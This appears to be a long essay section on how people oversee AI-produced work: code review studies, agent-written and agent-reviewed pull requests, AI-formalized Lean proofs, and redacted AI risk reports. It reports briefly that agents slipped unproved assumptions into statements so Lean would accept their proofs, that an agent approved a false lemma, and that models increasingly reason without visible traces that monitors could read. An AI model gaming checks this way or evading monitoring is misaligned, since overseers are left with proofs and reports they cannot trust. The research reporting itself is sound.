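On sites such as GitHub, a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request", a page with the changed lines, a description, a discussion and a button for accepting the change. Suppose an online shop wants new discounts for its members. Someone opens an issue, which is a numbered entry in the project's list of things to do, asking for 10% off at membership levels 2 to 4 and 25% off from level 5. A programmer or an AI agent then submits this change:

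```
- if (level >= 5) discount = 0.20
+ if (level > 2 and level < 5) discount = 0.10
+ if (level >= 5) discount = 0.25
```

Programmers call this display a diff. The minus sign marks a line the change removes, and the plus signs mark lines it adds. A link in the description opens the issue. The version history lists every earlier saved change, or commit, with its author, date and a short message. A display called "blame" shows the last commit that changed each line, so the reviewer can see who set the old 20% discount and why. Automated tests run the new code on known cases. If they cover levels 1, 3 and 5, they all pass, and the page shows a green tick.

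The change is still wrong, because "Level > 2" starts at level 3, so members at level 2 get no discount. The issue gives the right rule and the diff shows the faulty line, but the reviewer still has to compare the two and notice the difference. If nobody does, the tools become useful again once someone corrects the line, because its authorship record leads back to the commit that introduced the error. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes this method, which is called SZZ.

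### Which file comes first

The faulty line is a simplified version of one planted in the experiment in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022). Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, and the experiment tested whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find. The researchers asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files, without telling them that it contained defects. One file had the discount error. Another was missing one instruction, which doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. About half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw those two files swapped.

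| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The difference for the shipping error could be due to chance. For the discount error, the paper reports 64% lower odds of detection when the file came last. Odds are the number of people who found the error divided by the number who didn't, so the chance of finding it fell by less than 64%, by about two fifths.

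Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters said afterwards that a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects.

The order of files clearly matters, but a better order may mostly shift reviewers' attention from one file to another. Participants found an average of 1.04 of the two defects with one order and 0.88 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To help reviewers catch more errors overall, a tool would have to identify the riskiest files and put them first.

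The 61% detection rate is more relevant to the thesis. The correct discount rule was in a comment a few lines above the faulty code, so reviewers had the claim and the evidence on the same screen, and a link could not have brought the evidence much closer. Even when that file came first, 39% of them missed the error.

Data from real projects weakly support the experiment's result. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that the share of changed files that were later part of a bug fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in position 30. These figures can't isolate the effect of position, because only large pull requests have a 30th file and a later fix may concern a bug introduced before or after the change.

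The size of a pull request had a clearer effect on reviewers' attention. Each extra file cut the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would cut them by about 60% (0.913^10 ≈ 0.40). But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult code. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of how well a review worked.

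### Splitting changes and following links

Reviewers often complain about "tangled" changes, which mix unrelated work. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether separating the work helps. Twenty-eight developers and students reviewed about 100 changed lines in a small arcade game, with three planted defects. Half received everything in one pull request, and the others received two, one for a new enemy's behaviour and one for a reorganization of existing code.

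| | One tangled change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Only the drop in false alarms was statistically significant, and with 14 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate effect on defects. The experiment with linked action logs in the previous section had a similar result, as better organization prevented false alarms without exposing more errors. One false alarm here came from a reviewer who wrongly said that only one class used a certain method, a mistake that better context can prevent. Only one of the 28 participants across both groups found the third defect. An earlier study by Tao and Kim found more benefit from splitting changes, with students completing review tasks better in a similar amount of time.

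Reviewers also share links by hand. *An ML-based Approach to Predicting Software Change Dependencies* (2025) summarizes a study by Wang and colleagues that found 39,686 links in 19,268 reviews from two large open-source projects, OpenStack and Qt. Most led to other parts of the same project, such as source code and bug reports. People shared them mainly to give context or elaborate on a point, according to *Understanding Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2022), and surveyed developers said the practice was useful.

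The links can become a burden themselves. In *AILINKPREVIEWER*, Trakoolgerntong, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a pull request for the web toolkit Bootstrap with 59 links, which would take about an hour to open at a minute each. They built a browser extension that summarizes linked pages so that reviewers don't have to leave the review, and seven members of their own research group tried it. The five who filled in the survey rated it 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use but 3.4 for usefulness. The study didn't measure whether the previews helped anyone find a defect.

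### More code than people can read

These experiments used changes of a few hundred lines at most and set no time limit. Reviewers at work increasingly face larger changes and have limited time. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to a headline in the French trade site LeMagIT about Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The share in May was just over 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

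The amount of code has grown too. The Next Web reported that a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, the news site Infobae, reporting on the October filing, gave a figure of more than 45 times, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. More code doesn't mean proportionally more useful work, but reviewers have to read it whether or not it is useful. In an internal poll that The Next Web also reported, the median researcher estimated that output had risen roughly fourfold.

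Anthropic is unusual, but review queues have grown elsewhere. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) draws on 50 documents from companies, project maintainers and programmers about how agents are changing pull requests. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, compared the periods when each of its customers used AI least and most, with data on 22,000 developers. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. The customers may have changed in other ways between the two periods, and developers may have reviewed some of the code in places that Faros doesn't record.

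Better tools may not keep up with the volume of changes. Suppose a reviewer spends eight hours a day on eight changes, an hour on each, and a new tool cuts each review to 45 minutes. If agents double the number of changes, she has only 30 minutes for each. She can let the queue grow, read less carefully or refuse some changes.

Many projects have restricted who may submit changes, the response that Treude and Baltes most often found in actual use. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for, and the web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers. Reviewers' lack of capacity came up in 35 of the 50 documents, and in every type of source. The complaint that nobody keeps the prompts and decisions behind AI-written code came up in 22, mainly from companies, including two whose products store those records.

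At least one measure of oversight has improved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked agent-written pull requests in public projects. The share that developers merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. Agents' code gets less independent review than people's code if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer.

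### When AI agents write or review the code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Each conversation began with a comment on a particular block of changed code.

Review conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The extra comments may not reflect closer scrutiny, because an agent that replies to every comment makes a conversation longer. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to make a separate pull request, the reviewer asked where it was, and the agent answered that it couldn't create one.

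When an AI agent made the first comment, 85–87% of review conversations ended there, compared with about half when a person reviewed human-written code. Developers can act on a comment without replying, so a missing reply doesn't prove that nobody read it. But on human-written code, a related change directly followed 24.5% of the agents' opening reviews, compared with 47.6% of people's.

The figures for explicit suggestions, in which the reviewer supplies replacement code, show the effect of volume most clearly:

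| Reviewer | Suggestions | Share adopted | Adopted (approximate) | Not adopted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25,673 | 56.5% | 14,500 | 11,200 |
| AI agents | 88,011 | 16.6% | 14,600 | 73,400 |

Developers adopted as many suggestions from the agents as from people, but they received about six AI suggestions for every one they used, compared with fewer than two from people. An AI reviewer therefore does some of the work of finding problems but gives developers the new work of sorting through its comments. Adoption is a rough sign of quality, since a developer can reject a good suggestion or accept a bad one. The agents have also improved since these conversations, so their adoption rate may now be higher.

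### Load, polish and lost intent

Counts like these don't explain why reviews succeed or fail. To find possible reasons, Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads in which programmers discuss review. Language models labelled the claims in these sources, and the researchers used the labels to map 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Three parts of the map bear most directly on the thesis.

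AI-written code can make review harder in three ways. First, more code leads reviewers to read each change less closely and wears down their motivation, so they miss more errors. Second, AI-written code tends to look tidy and conventional, so reviewers lower their guard, although those who are already suspicious of AI code read it more carefully. Third, a reviewer can ask a colleague why she wrote a line in a certain way, but may have nobody to ask about agent-written code and then has to reconstruct its purpose from the code itself.

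The map also contains a feedback loop. A reviewer who skims a change learns little about how it works, so she is less able to judge the next change to the same code. Programmers call the gap between the code a team has and the code it understands "comprehension debt". Skimming also gives reviewers less practice in finding errors. If this is right, a heavy review load now makes reviews worse later, even if the load stops growing.

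The map records what programmers believe, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a set of claims for others to test. Some of the articles come from companies that sell review tools, and language models may have written some of the posts. The map is still useful for judging what better links could achieve. Better links could restore lost intent and might save a little time on each change, but they would do little to help a reviewer who is tired or who trusts tidy code.

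### Links from code to the prompt behind it

Several products from 2026 try to restore the lost intent by keeping the agent session, the record of a person's instructions and what the agent did in response. They apply the idea of a provenance record to individual code changes.

Entire, a company that builds on the standard version-control program Git, saves a "checkpoint" with each commit an agent makes. The checkpoint holds the prompts, the full transcript, the agent's tool calls and the files it touched. A reviewer who wonders about the discount line could check whether the request said "levels 2 to 4" or "above level 2". If it said "levels 2 to 4", the agent made the mistake, and if it said "above level 2", the person who gave the instruction did.

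Delta, from the code editor company Zed, moves the review into the conversation with the agent. A reviewer opens a side conversation with its own copy of the code, asks the agent to explain or revise something, and leaves comments that stay attached to the code as it changes. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and by mid-September 33 people had made 570 changes this way. The Linux kernel project asks contributors only to add an "Assisted-by" tag to work made with AI tools. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a research tool that stores a more detailed history for each small piece of code, including which failed test led the agent to change it.

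It is not known whether any of this helps reviewers find defects. In Treude and Baltes's collection, 22 documents contain complaints about lost records, but none of them reports a test of this. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which developers will review agent-written changes with the diff alone, the diff and the prompt, the diff and a short explanation, or the diff and the full session. They will measure defects found, false alarms and time.

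There are reasons to expect modest results. A session transcript is a kind of action log, and better access to logs helped people look things up more than it helped them notice errors. Reading a long transcript also takes time the reviewer could spend on the code. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), developers disagreed about whether seeing the AI conversation would change how they review a colleague's code. They agreed more about their own work, where they wanted to know which lines the AI had written so they could check them.

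Labelling code as AI-written has had mixed results. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, people who knew that a model had written some code searched and verified more, and repaired the code better. The study had 28 students and used short fragments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites it as a reason to show where code came from during review. Singh and colleagues later had 385 developers decide whether to accept code revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written, and found no clear effect of the label. Developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex.

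*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both experiments and reports a survey of 239 programmers about what they need before approving a change. For AI-written code, 55.2% said working through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. They relied less on test coverage. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the answers suggest that reviewers of AI code want more time to think a change through at least as much as they want more records.

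### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026) takes the opposite view from the makers of session records, arguing in *The End of Code Review* that people should stop reviewing routine changes and let AI agents do it. Agents can find defects, enforce style and spread knowledge faster and more cheaply, he writes, while developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review and often wait more than a day for a response. In his view, the worst arrangement is for agents to write the code and people to review it, because people approve plausible code without really checking it and the queue grows as agents get faster. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

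Monperrus's criticism of human review fits the experiments, in which reviewers missed more than half of the planted defects even in short changes and without time pressure. His evidence for the agents is weaker. He relies heavily on SWE-bench, a test in which the best agents resolve more than 80% of real problems reported by users of open-source software. Fixing a reported problem is different from noticing an unreported one, as the discount error shows. The fairest test would give people and agents the same changes with the same hidden defects, and he doesn't report one.

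A common objection is that an AI reviewer may share the AI writer's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes ten errors, and five come from a misunderstanding that the reviewing agent shares. If the reviewer catches 80% of the other five and none of the shared ones, six errors remain. Adding more reviewers based on the same model can't bring the number below five. A reviewer that doesn't have the misunderstanding and catches 80% of all errors would cut the six to about one. Tests don't necessarily help, because an agent that misreads the discount rule can write a test that expects level 2 members to pay full price.

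Monperrus accepts the risk and recommends several independent reviewers, possibly built on different models, with specialized ones for security. This is reasonable, but the projects in Zhong and colleagues' data were not doing it. In 94% of conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the agent was reviewing its own work. There were only 928 such conversations, all from before December 2025. The arrangement has since become common enough that *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) studies it under the name "closed-loop AI review".

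Accountability would remain a problem even if the agents made no more mistakes than people, because someone has to answer for a change that leaks customers' data. In Rahman, Alam and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of programmers gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in the planning of software and in monitoring after its release, and that agents can pass uncertain cases to a person. Passing cases on works only if the agent recognizes that they are uncertain. A human reviewer doesn't guarantee accountability either, if she approves changes she hasn't understood.

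Review is one of the ways a team learns how its own software works, and this objection is the hardest to answer with better AI. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) argues that tools which only post comments miss much of what reviewers do. Zhong and colleagues' data support this. Questions about what the code does or why the author wrote it that way made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code and 17% of those on AI-written code. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about improving the code or fixing defects.

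Monperrus expects agents to write explanations and summaries whenever a change goes in, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal conversations. The explanations may well be better than what a busy colleague would write. But nobody has to read them, whereas reviewers have to read at least some of the code before they approve it. The low click rates on citations suggest that many people would skip the summaries. If agents handle the routine changes, the people who judge the high-risk ones will also have had less practice with the code.

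## Computer-checked proofs: what remains when every step is verified

In mathematics, a program can do the kind of comparison that reviewers missed in the discount example. Every step of a proof written in a formal language depends on definitions and results that a reader can look up, and a proof checker tests whether the step follows from them. These proofs come closer to complete traceability than any other AI output, so better links can't remove the work that people still have to do on them.

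### What a proof checker does

Lean is the proof checker that AI companies use most. Here is a small theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The top line is the statement, and the three lines below it are the proof. Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines an even number as one that equals some whole number plus itself. The proof first names the number *m* for which *a* = *m* + *m*, then the number *n* for which *b* = *n* + *n*. Its last line gives *m* + *n* as the corresponding number for *a* + *b*, and `omega`, a routine for simple arithmetic, confirms that *a* + *b* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*).

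Lean expands these lines into a much longer proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. On Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained that Lean translates an argument down to the axioms of mathematics. If the last line used *m* + *n* + 1 instead, Lean would report an error.

A reader can also ask Lean which axioms a proof uses, which matters because authors can add their own. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) added an axiom from which anything follows so that he could state a famous theorem in Lean without proving it. That was fine for his purpose, but such an axiom would make a supposed proof worthless. Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let the security company produce a bogus proof with Lean's usual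 marks of approval. An extra entry in the list of axioms revealed that the proof was bogus.

### Blueprints and proofs with levels

Lean code is hard to read as mathematics, so large projects often start from a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language divided into definitions, lemmas (intermediate results) and theorems. Each item links to its formal statement in Lean and to the earlier items it relies on. Software draws these links as a dependency graph and colours the items that Lean has checked. A reader can start at the main theorem, follow the graph down to a lemma she doubts and open its formal statement.

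The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had proposed a related design in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). In his format, a proof has a few main steps, each with its own proof made of smaller steps, down to steps that are obvious. A reader can stop at the level that convinces her and read further only where she has doubts. She still has to judge the lowest steps herself when the proof is on paper, but in Lean the kernel can check them for her.

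The graphs can be far too large to read. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a project led from Tsinghua University whose graph for one theorem has 30,298 statements and 186,187 links, with chains up to 458 levels deep. At one minute per link, checking the graph by hand would take about 3,100 hours.

### Fermat's Last Theorem: one line to read

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the proof is 13 million lines of Lean.

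According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics the people in charge supplied was the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the agents, occasionally told them what to prioritize. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, reviewed each other's statements, and proved them. Their reviews caught several false statements early but weren't reliable. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first agent had only argued about.

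A mistake like that wastes time but shouldn't make the result wrong. The kernel won't accept a proof of a false lemma, and a true lemma about the wrong thing won't support the next step. The final statement uses only concepts that were already in Mathlib, which human experts review, so none of the agents' own definitions can change what it means. It was therefore reasonable for people to read one line and have the machine check the other 13 million.

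The team did need to make sure the machine had checked the whole proof. The agents' platform had tested each theorem separately, with the statements it relied on assumed to be true. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. The build would have failed if the result used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Another program compared the final statement with a reference file, and a second, independently written kernel accepted every part.

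Buzzard, who leads a five-year project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, checked it from outside. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how he also looked for attempts to cheat. He had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the 100 or so it found, and saw that they only set up a convenient shortcut.

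A navigation tool did play a large part in writing the proof. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared dependency graph. The platform also made Lean faster and let agents search for earlier results, so it's unclear how much the graph contributed. The agents used the graph mainly to decide what to prove next, so this is better evidence that graphs help produce work than that they help people oversee it.

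### The classification: thousands of lines to read

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are of whole numbers. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

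People had more to do in this project. They gave the agents a blueprint with 108 milestones, which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents as an interactive map. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reports that agents soon began adding unproved assumptions to the statements they had to prove. The article compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy trucks while assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted the proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. Later, when the agents were writing plenty of code but making little progress, people split the work into smaller tasks and made the agents explain how the pieces would combine.

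The project also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom listed 34 as noteworthy. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by John Walter for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups from one family always gives groups in the same family, but the agents found a case where it doesn't. The theorem is still true, but Axiom needed another way to prove it. Axiom consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976.

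Walter's argument and its references had been available to group theorists for 40 years, but apparently nobody had tested that step closely enough. This is evidence for recording exactly what each step depends on, and stronger evidence for having a machine check it.

The final statement is much harder to check than Fermat's. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means. Many of them define the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to no larger family, and most of these groups aren't in Mathlib yet. At a minute per line, a specialist could read the definitions in about 93 hours, compared with more than 700,000 hours for the whole proof. But when Buzzard wrote the post in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

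He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If an agent had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean could not have accepted a proof. This reasoning rules out missing groups better than extra ones. The statement, as 机器之心 describes it, is that every finite simple group matches something on the list, which would still be true if the list also contained a group that didn't belong.

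### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Buzzard's simplest example of a misstatement is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are "natural numbers" and *n* is at least 3. It looks right but is false in Lean, where 0 counts as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A valid disproof would take only a line or two, and a careless user could present it as a computer-checked proof that Fermat was wrong.

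Other unintended statements are true only because nothing meets their conditions. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers. Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mini-course in Hanoi, advise readers to ask whether a theorem's conditions can ever be met. This can be hard to tell when the statement is long and its conditions are technical.

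A proof can also cover less than readers expect. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper is about Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Someone who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could still easily assume that Lean has checked the main result, just as a reader may take a working citation link as proof that the source supports the claim.

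### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, address the second remaining task in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They criticise AI companies for using famous problems as benchmarks, but their argument applies equally to a proof that nobody has read.

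The Fermat proof shows that a proof can be checked and still be very hard to understand. Claude itself described it as "not readable as mathematics". Anthropic removed the agents' comments before release because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and about two in five theorem statements in the files repeat another one word for word. Buzzard's project is slower partly because he wants people to learn from it and reuse it. In his slides for *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he describes spending most of 2025 on a result he didn't logically need to formalize, because he wanted some of the key concepts in Mathlib.

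The lack of a readable formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does little harm, because number theorists already understand Wiles's argument. It would matter more for a new result whose only proof is millions of lines of code. Mathematicians could rely on the result, but they might not learn which idea made the proof work or where else to use it.

Checking a proof first can make it easier to understand later. The mathematician Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own proofs and asked others to formalize it. Lean (2026) reports that Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and quotes Scholze calling the Lean software "an assistant in navigating" it. This is one of the clearest cases of a tool helping people navigate an argument too complicated to hold in their heads.

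Experts have also understood at least one major proof that an AI system found. In November, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on a broad class of problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have gone through the proof and understood it. With a certificate for the right statement, experts can concentrate on why the result holds without worrying at every step that the proof might be wrong.

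Some mathematicians now want a formal check before they read an AI-written argument. One, quoted on skybrian-links, received a 12-page AI-written argument and replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics by AI. He asked for a Lean version and had it four hours later. He had reason to be cautious, because he had missed a mistake in another AI-written document, and an AI system then exposed it with a counterexample.

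Formal proofs may be arriving faster than people can review them. Mathlib has around 3,000 proposed changes waiting, according to The Next Web. Its maintainers don't accept reviews by AI, and its rules require contributors to understand any AI-written content they submit. Lean can confirm that a proposed proof is valid, but reviewers also have to decide whether its definitions are general enough for others to build on.

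### Why a passenger forecast is different

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that formal proof could let people oversee AI work they could never read in full. A machine would check the long argument, leaving the person to check that the short statement being proved expresses what they meant. He thinks this could reach well beyond mathematics, because most of what people care about, including love, might be expressible in a formal language. The idea already works for some software, where engineers can write down exactly what a program must do. His example is Amazon's cloud division, which uses Lean to verify a language for access permissions.

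Suppose the rail report gets its forecast of 6.2 million passengers by multiplying a current figure of 5 million by a growth factor of 1.24. Lean could confirm the multiplication, and in principle a much longer calculation starting from the survey data. But it would prove only that there will be 6.2 million passengers if the survey is accurate, fares stay the same and past growth continues. Lean couldn't determine from its axioms whether fares will stay the same. An agent could also add a convenient assumption, as Axiom's agents did, and the proof would still be valid.

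The number of conclusions is another obstacle. All 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof serve one result, so nobody has to read the others to trust it. Many of the 200 claims in the rail report matter to the reader in their own right. Even if an agent formalized every claim, the analyst would have to compare each formal statement with the original sentence, which might take longer than reading the sources. She could rely on a language model's translation, as ReasonDiag does for its logic checks, but then a mistranslated claim could pass the check.

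Many of the claims also have no agreed formal meaning. "Most residents along the route want the line" depends on whether a survey of one town can represent the whole route, and statisticians could reasonably disagree about that. With a formal definition of "representative", the disagreement would be about the definition instead.

Lean's list of axioms may be its most useful feature to borrow. If the forecasting program printed every assumption that the 6.2 million depends on, the analyst could see that the forecast assumes unchanged fares and ask the operator whether it plans to raise them.

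## Limits that links do not remove: access, expertise and authority

Better links would not be enough for the analyst in the transport ministry if the consultancy that ran the forecasting program keeps its files secret, if she knows too little about transport modelling to recognize a bad assumption, or if the ministry has already announced the line and nobody will act on what she finds.

### What outside reviewers saw and the public did not

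Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is easy to navigate. Its argument about misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) has eight numbered claims, each with its own heading and page number. But the public version leaves out material that Anthropic considers confidential.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public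 could have followed every reference in the published report without learning this. But the reviewers worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

A second case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

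A citation to Anthropic's public sentence would pass any audit of citation support, because the source matches the claim exactly. The sentence may be true, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to the line, or how unsure Anthropic was about which side it fell on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version and other non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

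In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions but often not the reasons for them. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

British MPs then asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers' work. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Her reason has some merit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risks METR was assessing. But it applies much less to a confidential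 copy. Byrne (2026), who chairs the MPs' committee, requested one the same day, with a deadline of 11 December.

These cases are strong evidence that access can be the limit on oversight, at least for people outside the company, but they don't show that access is enough. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what the evidence showed overall. MPs who received the full report would face the same difficulty with less technical training.

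### Records that nobody kept or released

Companies that build AI systems for scientific research have less reason to be secretive, and most of them do publish their code. For *Autonomous Research Agents*, the researchers searched for papers on such systems up to June 2026 and recorded what the developers of 24 of them had made public:

| Made public | Systems (of 24) | What it helps a reviewer find out |
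|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) | What the system was built to do |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) | What instructions the model received |
| How results were selected | 16 (67%) | Whether the paper reports a typical run or the best one |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) | Whether a particular run can be repeated, or what happened in it |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat the run. An execution trace is a log of the agent's actions. The survey counts a system if its developers released either one. The developers of ResearchAgent, for example, released seeds but no traces, so fewer than nine systems may have come with traces. For systems without traces, a reviewer can read the program but can't follow a number in the paper back to the run that produced it.

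The survey probably makes the systems look better than they are, because nobody tested whether the released code still runs. Its sample is also small, and one person did most of the classification. A second person classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first 90% of the time on released files, but only 60% on whether developers had disclosed how they selected results. The second person read only abstracts, which seldom mention how developers selected results. The low rate for seeds and traces doesn't depend on which systems the survey included, since it was also low (42%) among the 19 that did AI research.

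Whether a system keeps full records depends partly on its design. Adam, a "robot scientist" from the 2000s, was built to log its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. Today's agents are more flexible and do far more varied work, so a complete record is harder to define. Their developers could still save the random seed and log of every run.

Some of the missing information is never written down. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and OpenAI both report that models are solving more problems without visible reasoning. For those problems, the displays of reasoning traces described earlier would have little or nothing to show, because there is no record to link to.

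### Well-built experiments that did not answer the question

Even a complete record has to be judged by someone who understands it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

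This failure was different from the misattributed results in the section on provenance, because an experiment can fail to address the researchers' question even when the number comes from the right run and the run works as described. To notice this, a reader has to know which alternatives the experiment should rule out and which comparisons would be convincing. A link from the number to the run can't give the reader that knowledge.

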